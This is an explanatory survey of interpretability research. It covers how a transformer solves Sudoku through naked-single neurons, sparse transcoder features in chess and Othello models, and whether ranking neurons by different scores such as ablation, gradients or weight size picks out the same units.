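A Sudoku solver has to decide which cell to fill and which digit to put there, and the first decision can be the harder one. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to fill cells from top left to bottom right, and it solved only 7.2% of puzzles. A second model, trained on the order in which a solving program had filled the cells, solved 87.18%. It filled 94.23% of cells correctly when it chose the order itself and 99.02% when it was given the program's next cell, so most of its mistakes came from choosing a cell too early.

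*Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025) used a model of the same size but changed the training sequences. Shah and colleagues wrote each move as three tokens, for row, column and digit. The newer model has one token for each combination of the three, so it chooses the cell and the digit in a single step. Its training sequences also include guesses, some of which fail. The model solved 98.9% of puzzles.

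Kniazev and Fijalkow's model follows this design, with eight layers of 3,456 neurons each. There are 729 possible moves, one for each digit in each of the 81 cells. The input lists the clues and then the moves made so far. A few extra tokens mark events such as making a guess or withdrawing a failed one. According to OpenML (2022), most puzzles in the dataset have 23 to 26 clues, which leaves more than 50 cells to fill. After training on 2.7 million puzzles, the model solved 97.5% of 150,000 test grids.

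The program that produced the training sequences first fills all the naked singles, in random order. When none remain, it looks for hidden singles, which are digits with only one possible place left in a row, column or box. If it finds neither, it guesses a digit in one of the cells with the fewest candidates, and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction.

Recognising naked singles greatly helps the model predict moves in this order. If there are three on the board, the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/3 and every other move zero, including any hidden singles, which are equally correct. Giannoulis and colleagues trained their model to treat both kinds of single as valid next moves, so telling them apart was less useful. Looking for the same neurons in that model would show whether they depend on the solver's order.

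### Which digits are in each row, column and box

To recognise a naked single, the model needs information about which digits are already in the cell's row, column and box. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes to find out how the model stores this information. Probes for the digit in each cell reached an accuracy of at most about 0.8, but probes for whether a given row, column or box contains a digit were almost perfect from the middle layers on, for all 243 combinations of the nine digits with the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

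This form of storage suits Sudoku's rules because a digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box, so a linear probe can identify candidates by adding three signals. Some attention heads specialise in particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the logits of digits already there. When the researchers replaced the output of three such heads with its average, the logits of illegal moves rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in each head's own area and fell slightly in a comparable area elsewhere on the board.

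Counting the digits in a cell's row, column and box is not enough to identify a naked single, because the same digit can be counted more than once. In the example above, the row, column and box contain 11 digits in total, but only eight different ones. Another cell could have five digits in its row, the same five in its column and one of them again in its box. That is also 11 digits, but the cell still has four candidates. The model has to work out whether each digit is excluded before it can tell that only one remains.

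### The activation gap

To find neurons that respond to naked singles, Kniazev and Fijalkow paired each of the 81 cells with each of the 3,456 neurons in the last layer, which makes 279,936 pairs. They gave each pair a score:

activation gap = (mean of a when the cell has one candidate) − (highest mean of a for any other number of candidates)

The activation gap is a stricter version of selectivity, which compares a neuron's average activation on positions that have a feature with its average on all other positions. Suppose a neuron's mean activation is 4.0 when a cell has one candidate and 3.0 when it has two, and falls steadily to zero as the number of candidates rises. If its average over all positions with more than one candidate is 1.0, its selectivity is 3.0, and it looks like a good detector of naked singles. But its activation gap is only 1.0, because it responds almost as strongly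 to cells with two candidates.

Nearly all pairs had a gap close to zero, but a small group had much higher values. A cut-off of 3.0 isolated 91 neurons. This cut-off is better justified than most because it separates two groups. If no pairs lie between them, any cut-off in that range selects the same neurons. A cut-off such as an R² of 0.7 can fall in the middle of a continuous spread, where a small change adds or removes many neurons. Counting the neurons at 2.5 and 3.5 would show how clear the separation is.

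The neurons' coverage of the board is further evidence that they belong in one group. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one neuron each and ten have two, which accounts for all 91 neurons. The cut-off did not require every cell to have a neuron, and if each neuron had been assigned a cell at random, about 26 cells would have had none.

The score compares averages, so it cannot show how reliable each neuron is. A neuron could miss some naked singles, or respond to a few cells with two candidates, and still have a large gap between its averages. Precision and recall for each neuron would measure reliability and allow a direct comparison with the pattern neurons in Othello.

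### Committing to a cell

The residual stream usually encodes the correct digit before it reaches the last MLP. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the unembedding at that point and compared the logits of the nine digits for each naked single. The correct digit had the highest logit in 98.77% of more than a million cases.

The naked-single neurons then raise all nine digits of their cell by nearly the same amount. Going by the output weights, the average effect on these logits is +3.00, and it varies by only about 0.10 between digits. The average effect on other cells is −0.02. Raising the eight wrong digits along with the right one may seem odd, but it makes sense if the probability of a move is split into two factors:

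P(8 in this cell) = P(this cell) × P(8, given this cell)

Adding the same amount to all nine of a cell's logits increases the first factor and leaves the second unchanged. If the logit for 8 was three higher than the next digit's, it still is, but the model is now more likely to choose that cell over others. The neurons therefore determine which cell to fill, the decision that caused most of the errors in Shah and colleagues' model. In the 1.23% of cases where a wrong digit ranked first, they would promote that digit just as strongly, and other neurons in the layer would have to correct the mistake.

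*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found "prediction" neurons with a similar role in language models. These neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens and leave most others alone. For example, one promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly used as years.

One experiment on a single puzzle also suggests that the model handles the cell and the digit separately. The board had one naked single, the 8 in row 2, column 6. An edit to the residual stream after a middle layer suppressed 8 as a candidate for row 2. The model then gave 8 a tiny probability and shifted probability to other digits in the same cell.

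### Switching the neurons off

For the ablation test, Kniazev and Fijalkow used 1,000 boards with two naked singles. On each board, they took the cell the model was about to fill and set its one or two neurons to their average activation. The other naked single served as a control.

| | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct digit in the target cell | −11.4 | −0.59 |
| Correct digit in the other cell | +0.66 | not given |

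The fall of 11.4 is much larger than the +3.00 calculated from the output weights, which the paper presents as the boost from an active neuron. On that reading, removing one neuron should lower the logit by about 3, and removing two by about 6. The figures are consistent if +3.00 is the effect per unit of activation. Ablating a neuron that is normally 3.8 above its average would then lower the logit by 3.8 × 3.00 = 11.4, and 3.8 is plausible for neurons whose activation gap is above 3.0.

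A fall of 11.4 in the logit reduces the odds of a move by a factor of about 90,000, so the target cell must have lost almost all its probability on a typical board. The average drop in probability was only 0.59 because the model had initially split its probability roughly evenly between the two naked singles.

The small rise in the other cell's logit probably has two causes. The neuron slightly lowers the logits of other cells, so removing it raises them, which accounts for roughly 0.1 of the 0.66. Most of the rest may come from the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the unembedding. Removing a large contribution makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that influence the output through this step. In another test of the Sudoku model, the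 chosen move had an average logit of 16.8, and enlarging a logit of that size by 3 or 4% would be enough to explain the rest of the rise.

The test shows that the neurons matter when two naked singles compete, but an effect is easier to find in this case because the other cell keeps its own neuron and gets a large boost while the target gets none. On a board with only one naked single, no other cell gets this boost, and the model might choose the right cell even without the neuron. Kniazev and Fijalkow could test this directly, since their data had 80,919 such positions.

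Even so, an effect of 11.4 is about 60 times the 0.18 estimated earlier for an average pattern neuron in Othello. One likely reason is that Kniazev and Fijalkow trained without dropout, so the model needed fewer backups. Position in the network may also matter, since a neuron in the last MLP has no later layers to compensate for its loss.

### What other rankings would select

The naked-single neurons would rank near the top by some measures and near the bottom by others. When researchers measure a neuron's effect by the difference between two moves' logits, the result depends on which moves they compare. If they compare 8 with another digit in the same cell, a naked-single neuron scores almost zero, because it raises both logits equally. If they compare 8 with the correct digit in another cell, the effect is about 12. The first comparison would suggest that nearly all of the effect comes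 from earlier layers, while the second would point to the last layer. Both results would be correct, because the first comparison measures the choice of digit and the second measures the choice of cell.

The choice between logits and probabilities matters too, as it did in the Othello ablations. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the MLPs in GPT-2 XL seemed more important at the last word of a sentence's subject when it measured probability instead of a logit difference.

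Ranking neurons by how often ablation makes the model place a wrong digit would probably miss the naked-single neurons on boards with two naked singles. Without the neuron for one cell, the model fills the other cell, which is also correct. Ranking by mean activation would also place these neurons low, because they are rarely active. Positions in Kniazev and Fijalkow's data average 2.2 naked singles, so a given cell is a naked single in about 2.7% of positions. A neuron with an activation of 4 in those positions and 0 elsewhere has a mean of only 0.11. Ranking by peak activation would place it much higher.

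Output weights could provide an independent check. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identifies prediction neurons by the high kurtosis of their effects on the logits. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from a few extreme values, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A neuron that raises the logits of nine of the 729 moves equally and leaves the rest unchanged has a kurtosis of about 79. Ranking by kurtosis should therefore find the same 91 neurons without using information about candidates. It might also find neurons that promote a cell for other reasons.

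The activation gap can also miss relevant neurons. Suppose a neuron responds only when 8 is the last candidate in a particular cell. If each digit is equally common, the neuron is active in a ninth of that cell's naked singles. With an activation of 9 in those positions and 0 elsewhere, its mean for naked singles is 1.0, well below the cut-off. The method can find neurons that detect a naked single in a cell whatever the digit, but it would miss a set of nine neurons that each detected one digit.

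### Steps without an explanation

Kniazev and Fijalkow's explanation covers only naked singles, though they call it an end-to-end account of how the model solves a reasoning task. They show what the 91 neurons write to the residual stream, and that earlier layers record the digits present. Even for naked singles, they do not trace how the neurons combine this information to detect that exactly one candidate remains.

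Hidden singles need a different explanation. In the same example puzzle, the cell in row 3, column 7 has four candidates (1, 3, 6 and 8), so its naked-single neuron should be inactive. The cell must still be 1, because no other cell in the row can hold a 1. A neuron that raised the scores of all nine digits equally would help only if earlier layers had already scored 1 above 3, 6 and 8, which requires comparing the candidates of different cells.

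Guessing matters in a large share of puzzles. Giannoulis and colleagues report that seven human strategies, including naked and hidden singles, solve only 1.9 million of the 3 million puzzles in the dataset. They also found that 99.8% of randomly generated puzzles need at most one well-chosen guess, after which naked and hidden singles are enough to finish. Naked-single neurons may therefore help fill many cells even in hard puzzles, but they do not explain how the model chooses the guess or recovers from a bad one.

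Calculating the activation gap for cells with two candidates might reveal neurons that determine where the solver guesses. These neurons would have to stay inactive while any single remained on the board, so the comparison should include only positions with no singles left.

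## Tic-tac-toe, chess and small-board Othello: is the neuron the right unit?

The Othello and Sudoku studies mostly look for roles in single neurons. But a model can also store information in a direction of the residual stream and use it in an attention head, without any neuron being responsible. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough to show the difference between these two cases.

### Whose turn it is in tic-tac-toe

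Suppose a one-layer transformer learns to predict the next move in tic-tac-toe from the list of moves so far. X always starts, so it is X's turn after an even number of moves and O's after an odd number. Any empty square is legal for either player, so the model must distinguish X's marks from O's only to detect a completed line, which ends the game, or to choose good moves if it is trained on good players' games.

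In tic-tac-toe, each move enters the model as the sum of a vector for its square and a vector for its place in the move sequence. There are nine of each, and in a residual stream with 18 or more dimensions, 18 random vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent. Some direction then has a dot product of +1 with the vector for every odd place, −1 with the vector for every even place and 0 with the vector for every square. A linear probe could therefore identify whose turn it is perfectly from an untrained model, so its success on a trained model would not show that the model uses this information.

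An attention head could use this direction to attend only to every second earlier move, as some heads in Othello-GPT do, and so separate one player's marks from the other's. In a one-layer model the attention heads run before the MLP, so the head can't read whose turn it is from a neuron. A neuron could still be active only on X's turns, but it could affect only the logits.

A researcher could test which part matters by reversing the direction just before the attention heads and, in a separate run, ablating the neuron. If only the reversal makes the model mix up the two players' marks, the turn is stored in a direction and used by a head. A list of neurons and their roles would then either omit turn-tracking or credit it to the wrong part.

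### When one neuron serves several features

Even when the MLP does the computation, a role may not belong to any single neuron. Suppose a model represents each feature, such as "this square is empty", by activating two neurons together. Ten neurons form 45 pairs, so they can represent 45 features if few are present at once. Each neuron belongs to nine pairs, so it responds to nine possibly unrelated features. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call representing more features than there are neurons superposition.

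A transcoder is meant to undo the packing. It is a wider, sparser replacement for an MLP layer, trained to imitate it: it receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units and only a few can be active at a time. With enough units, it could give each of the 45 features its own. The usual version computes

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

where x is the MLP's input and ŷ is the imitation of its output. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each unit, called a learned feature, has a vector of reading weights (a row of W_E) and a vector of writing weights (a column of W_D), just as a neuron does. The important difference is that a neuron is part of the model, while a learned feature is part of an approximation to it.

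### Feature categories in a chess model

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied this method to BT4, a network from the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero. BT4 has 15 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers, compared with 8 layers and 512 numbers in Othello-GPT. Its input is the board itself, with one token per square, so it doesn't have to work out the position from a list of moves. It learned from games the program played against itself, using a search through possible continuations to help choose moves.

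BT4 is also far stronger than the other models need to be. Without search, it solved 93.2% of a set of puzzles requiring checkmate in one to five moves, and it won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

The researchers replaced each MLP in BT4 with a transcoder of 16,384 features, of which 30 can be active on any one square. They replaced the attention heads with similar sparse units, called Lorsa features, that carry information between squares. The replacements explain at least 60% of the variance in the original outputs, so they omit some of what BT4 computes.

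To label a feature, they looked at the squares where it was most active and wrote a rule for them. A program then checked the rule, counting the feature as active on a square if its activation was more than a tenth of its maximum. Here is one example from each category:

| Category | Rule for the square | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | It holds an opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
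| Source square | The model's top move starts here | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Target square | The model's top move ends here | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Value | Any square, if the position's predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Capture | One of the player's pawns can capture a piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Tactic | The opposing queen threatens to give checkmate here | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial relation | It has the same colour as the square of the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |
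| Piece movement | The player's knight can reach it | 100% | 61.3% |

Of the features the paper lists, only the three detection features would pass the F1 cut-off of 0.99 that *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* used for pattern neurons. The source-square feature has an F1 of about 0.03. Lin, Jin and colleagues think recall is often low because the rule is broader than the feature, which may respond only to certain kinds of move. If so, the label "source square" is accurate but omits most of what distinguishes the feature from other source-square features.

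A feature can also achieve high precision easily. One that was active only on the king's own square would score 100% on the spatial rule in the table. The percentage alone doesn't distinguish such a feature from one that covers every square of the king's colour, as the feature in the researchers' illustration of this category does.

All the listed examples of spatial relations and piece movement come from the replacements for attention heads. The list is only a selection, so MLP features may have these roles too, but a study of neurons alone would have missed these examples.

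### Testing the features in one position

Lin, Jin and colleagues tested several features in a position where White can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. Removing White's pawn from g2 raises the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the "own pawn" feature on g2 raises it to 90.6%. This is good evidence for the label, because switching off the feature has nearly the same effect as removing the pawn it is supposed to represent.

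The evidence for three bishop features is weaker. They carry the information that White's bishop on d3 controls h7, which the checkmate depends on. When the researchers blocked this information in all three, the probability of the checkmate fell only from 28.8% to 23.4%. It fell to 0.7% when they subtracted twice each feature's normal contribution. Subtracting the contribution once removes it, so subtracting it twice adds the opposite signal. The second result shows that BT4 responds to changes in this signal, but not that it depends on these three features.

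### How chess players rated neurons and features

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored the learned features and ordinary neurons from 1 to 5 on how consistent each unit's activations were and how complex its pattern seemed. They were not told which units were features and which were neurons.

| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder feature | 4.15 | 2.25 |
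| Lorsa feature | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neuron | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The gap in consistency is large and fits the idea that one neuron represents several features. The neurons' low complexity score doesn't necessarily mean they do simpler things, since a player who can't see a pattern has little complexity to rate.

The comparison favours transcoders in one respect, because they allow only 30 of their 16,384 features to be active on each square. The average feature is therefore active on fewer than 0.2% of squares, while nothing limits how often a neuron is active. Keeping only the 30 most active neurons on each square would make the comparison fairer. The ratings also measure how clear a unit looks to a person, and the model might still rely on units that look confusing.

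In a second chess study, *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network called MAIA-3 to predict human players' moves, which it does correctly 57.1% of the time. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, and also found clear features for tactics such as forks (one piece attacks two others) and pins (a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one). Some features made no sense from the position alone but became clear when the team saw which squares activated them. The researchers call these results preliminary.

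### Learned features in six-by-six Othello

Chess features are hard to check because a rule such as "threatens checkmate" covers many different situations. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang's master's thesis at UCLA, studies Othello, which has simpler rules. Zhang trained a six-layer model on random games played on a six-by-six board. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions, and each layer has 512 neurons. For positions with *n* legal moves, 99.62% of the model's top *n* moves are legal.

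Each transcoder has room for 8,192 features, but most of them never become active. The first layer has 543 that do, barely more than its number of neurons, while the last has 3,151. Zhang calls the features "neurons", although they belong to the transcoder. They include these roles, with the squares numbered from 0 to 35:

- **Move identity:** the last move was to square 32.
- **Move history:** nobody has played on square 19 yet.
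- **Square state:** square 8 holds an opposing disc.
- **Endgame:** at least 28 discs are on the board and fewer than three moves are legal.

For the move-history role, "nobody has played here" means the same as "this square is empty" outside the four centre squares, because a disc never leaves the board. The endgame feature resembles a clock neuron, as its activation rises from 0.9 at move 27 to 11.0 at move 32 in one game.

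Zhang fitted decision trees of up to ten levels to the features, using about 700 facts about the board and earlier moves. The share of features that the trees predict with an F1 above 0.99 falls from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last. Zhang trained the trees on balanced samples, in which the feature was active in half the positions. If the test samples were balanced too, the scores are higher than they would be in normal play. For example, a tree that correctly labels every active position but also labels 1% of inactive ones as active has an F1 of 0.995 on a balanced sample, but 0.67 if the feature is active in 1% of all positions.

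Zhang argues that superposition limited Singh and colleagues' trees for neurons to an R² of about 0.8, and that learned features remove this limit. But the two studies differ in their scores, samples, board sizes, tree depth and lists of facts. Fitting Zhang's trees to neurons from the same model would test this directly.

Zhang trained the transcoders to preserve the model's predictions, with a penalty on the number of active features, but did not require them to match the MLP's output. A transcoder could therefore arrive at the same moves by a different computation. All of them kept the share of legal moves above 99.2%, but this doesn't show, as Zhang concludes, that any features without a clear rule reflect the model itself.

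Six interventions, all in a single game, show that the model's later layers respond to individual features. The clearest intervention swapped the activations of the features "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18". The probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, while the probability of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

Changing the state of a square worked less well. When Zhang switched off nine features for an opposing disc on square 8, the probability of a move that would be legal without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%. But the combined probability of the two moves that depend on the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, so the model still got most of the information from elsewhere.

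### Circuits made of neurons

While researchers studying games moved towards learned features, two studies of language models supported using the neuron as the unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine how many units it takes to reproduce one behaviour. Their main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents".

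For each type of unit, Arora and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the others. If m is the difference between the two verbs' logits, the units kept, called a circuit, are scored by

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing kept) / (m in the full model − m with nothing kept)

A circuit that fully reproduces the behaviour scores 1. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to this, and a circuit built from sparse autoencoder features needed about as many features to do the same. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a layer's output into sparse features.

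Earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because they used the wrong baseline. They treated each number in the MLP's output as a neuron, although each one mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer. Using the neurons' own activations instead shrank the circuits by a factor of about 100.

With integrated gradients as the ranking score, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of learned features. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, a form of gradient times activation that calculates the gradient after replacing the model's curved functions with straight lines fitted to the current input. With this score, the gap closed. Whether neurons appear to be good units can therefore depend on how researchers rank them.

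Even in a small circuit, some neurons may not have a clear role. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. The roles of the other 234 neurons are less clear.

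### Learned features that match single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked whether transcoders find units other than the model's own neurons. They compared each learned feature's reading and writing weights with those of the neurons, and called the feature a neuron feature if both matched the same neuron with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7. Across 13 transcoders for language models, neuron features typically made up about half of feature activations in late layers, though they were a much smaller share of all features. They were rare in early layers.

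Neuron features were also more repeatable across pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. At a width of about 32,000, roughly 9,800 features reappeared in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. At a width of a million, only 22,000 features reappeared. A feature that depends on the random starting weights is weak evidence of a role in the original model.

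But transcoders found some things that single neurons miss. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. At their highest activations, neurons were about as consistent as learned features, but they were less consistent over their full range. For example, the language model Gemma 3 4B represents "red" with three neurons that also respond to other things, and transcoder features combine neurons to isolate the colour.

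These results don't settle the question for game models, which are smaller and trained on a much narrower task. Applying the same comparison of weights to the chess and Othello transcoders would show whether their clearest features are neurons the models already had. Move detectors would be a good place to start, because single neurons in the first layer of the full-size Othello model detect moves. The feature for "the last move was 32" in the six-by-six model may also be a single neuron.

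## What happens when the same neurons are ranked in several ways

No study seems to have ranked the neurons of one game model by several scores, labeled the top neurons on each list and compared the labels. The closest evidence is Nanda's work on the neuron L5N1393, which would rank low if neurons were scored by the damage from removing them, but near the top if they were scored by how much of a move's logit they can restore. That result covers one neuron and one pair of games. Broader comparisons come from language models, a small transformer trained on a number theory problem, image classifiers and a model of the fruit fly's visual system.

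### Eight scores in one language model

Shilov and colleagues tried eight ranking scores on Llama-3.1-8B, the language model in which they found six neurons that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". For each of a million prompts, they ranked the neurons in layers 0 to 29 at the point where the model predicts the next token, and kept the top five in each layer. They then grouped neurons that often reached the top five together.

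The researchers then tested the groups by switching neurons off (zero ablation) on about 850,000 prompts. Roughly, a group explains part of a prediction if switching it off in one or more layers changes the prediction a lot, while switching off the other neurons in those layers changes it little. A few neurons that rank highly on a large share of prompts stay on when the other neurons are switched off. Only the ranking score differed between runs.

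| Ranking score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token's log probability | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the output weights | 2.74% |
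| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

Shilov and colleagues also shuffled the members of the best run's groups within each layer. The shuffled groups explained 2.91% of prompts. So neurons chosen with a gradient and grouped at random explained slightly more prompts than neurons chosen by activation and grouped by how often they were active together.

Standardised activation had the lowest result of all, even though it measures how far a neuron is from its own average and so should keep constant neurons, like the invented neuron A, from filling the top five on every prompt. Apparently, many neurons that are unusually active on a prompt have little to do with the next token. Multiplying by the length of the output weights hardly helped either. The weaker scores don't include information about whether the prediction depends on what the neuron writes.

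The test favours gradients because it uses zero ablation, and activation times gradient estimates the effect of zero ablation. The result therefore shows that activation predicts ablation effects poorly in this model, but a very active neuron could still have a role that is easy to describe. Shilov and colleagues did not label the groups from all eight runs, so it is unclear whether the list of roles would have changed.

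Another language model sorted 5,281 groups from the main run into eight classes. The order of the classes depends on whether one counts groups or the prompts they explain. Grammar is the smallest class by number of groups, with 2.9%, but the fourth largest by number of prompts explained, with 15.3%. Groups that promote a topic's vocabulary make up 9.0% of groups but explain only 3.0% of prompts.

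### Removing a neuron or keeping only that neuron

The six neurons for "an" show how much a ranking can depend on the direction of the test. Shilov and colleagues switched off all the other neurons in the six layers, except the few that always stay on, and tried all 64 on/off combinations of the six. They measured the change in the prediction by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

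With all six neurons on, the divergence was 0.06, and with all six off it was 4.56. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so by this measure the six are practically tied and none seems to matter. Keeping only L14N11888 gave 0.68, so this neuron alone can prevent most of the divergence. Keeping L5N3846 as well lowered the divergence to 0.07.

So L14N11888 is the strongest of the six, but it is dispensable because the other five can replace it. Nanda gave the same explanation for L5N1393. But removing a neuron doesn't always understate its importance. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing L23N6134 alone raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

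### Average impact or difference in impact

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares two rankings in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a language model with gated neurons. A gated neuron has two vectors of reading weights, a gate g and a linear input r, and its activation is

a = Swish(g · x) × (r · x)

where x is the residual stream and Swish is a curve much like GELU. The paper defines a neuron's impact as the absolute value of r · x. One ranking uses the average impact over many inputs. The other uses the difference between the average impact on 10,000 questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a short passage continues, and on 10,000 random inputs.

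The researchers switched off the top 28 neurons in each ranking (25 according to the results table) and gave the model six standard tests.

| Neurons switched off | Average score | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | |
| Random choice | 60.5% | 0.1 |
| Highest average impact | 60.3% | 0.3 |
| Largest difference in impact | 42.8% | 17.8 |

The neurons with the highest average impact were hardly more important than random ones. A likely reason is that the score ignores the gate and the output weights, so a neuron can have a large r · x and still contribute almost nothing because its gate is closed. It's unlikely that these neurons made a large constant contribution, since setting them to zero would have removed it and probably done damage.

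Average impact still has some use. When the researchers ranked the neurons in each layer by impact and switched them off in bands of 50 per layer, a band's average impact correlated at 0.71 with the change in the model's loss. Switching off the top band changed the loss 159 times as much as switching off those in the middle. A ranking can evidently separate important from unimportant neurons in large groups and still be wrong about the few at the top, the ones researchers usually inspect.

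The second ranking found neurons that matter, but "HellaSwag neurons" would be the wrong label for them, even though it selected them by their response to HellaSwag. When the researchers switched them off, the HellaSwag score fell by 14.0 points, less than the average drop across the six tests, while the score on the trivia test TriviaQA fell from 36.3% to 2.0%. Random guessing gives about 25% on HellaSwag, so the model lost about a third of its lead over guessing on that test, compared with around half or more on each of the others. These neurons seem to do something general that is more prominent in HellaSwag questions than in random text.

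### Large output weights and different labels

The network most like a game model in these comparisons is the elliptic-curve transformer in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*. It has two layers and about 500,000 parameters, and every input has a known answer, rank 0 or rank 1. The study ranks the 512 neurons of the last MLP in two ways. One score measures how well a neuron's activation separates the classes:

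separation = |mean for rank 0 − mean for rank 1| / √(average of the two variances)

The other is the absolute size of the weight that connects the neuron to the difference between the two outputs.

The ten neurons with the largest output weights all rank outside the top 100 by separation. Ten neurons picked at random would do the same about 11% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with the two rankings being unrelated at the top, and it doesn't show that neurons with large weights tend to have poor separation.

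A low-ranked neuron can still separate the classes. The study added up the contributions of the neurons with the largest weights and measured the result by AUROC, the chance that a random rank 0 curve scores higher than a random rank 1 curve. With the top five neurons, the AUROC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. Adding the sixth, N199, raised it to 0.883. N199 is also outside the top 100 by separation, so it must carry useful information that many other neurons carry more clearly.

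The study also classifies the 20 neurons with the best separation in two ways. By activity, 17 are rank 0 detectors and 3 are rank 1 detectors. By the sign of their output weights, 17 push the model towards rank 0 and 3 push it towards rank 1. The two groups of three have no neurons in common. All three rank 1 detectors push towards rank 0, and the three neurons that push towards rank 1 are more active on rank 0 curves.

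The two labels agree for 14 of the 20 neurons. Two random assignments of 17 labels of one kind and 3 of the other would agree for 14.9 neurons on average, so 14 is no evidence that activity predicts the direction of a neuron's effect. The mismatched neurons do have small effects, with weights no larger than 0.27 in size, compared with up to 0.83 for the others. Ablating N405, one of the three rank 1 detectors, changed the difference between the outputs by only 0.026 on the curves where it is active, in the direction its weight implies.

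The model identifies rank 1 mainly by the absence of a push towards rank 0. The contributions of the 20 neurons add up to 9.71 on rank 0 curves but only 1.19 on rank 1 curves. Counting detectors by activity would wrongly suggest that three neurons push towards rank 1.

### Weight size in image classifiers

*Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the largest weights in image classifiers with the weights whose removal most reduced accuracy. Despite its title, the paper ranked individual weights, which are single connections, rather than whole neurons. At most, slightly over 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. Unrelated rankings would share 10%, so weight size was a weak guide to importance, but better than chance.

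Ranking weights by size looked much better when Chen and colleagues disturbed many weights at once. In the 18-layer network ResNet-18, adding a fixed amount to the largest tenth of the weights lowered accuracy on small colour images by 45.2 percentage points, while the same change to a random tenth lowered it by 6.3 points. They also removed weights and retrained the rest. In the deeper networks, only removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1% caused damage that retraining could not repair.

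The low overlap may partly reflect noise. As Chen and colleagues point out, removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than chance variation. If a ranking would come out differently on another set of images, no other score can match it well. A standard formula from statistics gives the approximate limit:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(repeatability of score 1 × repeatability of score 2)

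Repeatability here is the correlation between two rankings by the same score on different data. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* found a repeatability of 0.059 for single neurons. A score with that repeatability could reach a correlation of only about 0.24 with another score, even if the other score were perfectly repeatable and measured exactly the same thing. Anyone who reports that two rankings disagree should first show that each is repeatable.

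### Two classifications of the same neurons

Researchers can also disagree about roles without ranking neurons, if they classify them by different properties. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) assigns some roles by output weights alone. Its suppression neurons, the reverse of its prediction neurons, lower the scores of a particular set of tokens. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classify neurons by the relationship between what they read and what they write. They estimate that the earlier scheme covers only 1 to 5% of neurons, while theirs gives every neuron a class.

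Each gated neuron's output weights are compared with each of its two vectors of reading weights using cosine similarity. A similarity counts as clear if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

| Linear input compared with output | Gate clearly similar to output, or opposite | Gate not clearly related |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Clearly opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
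| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

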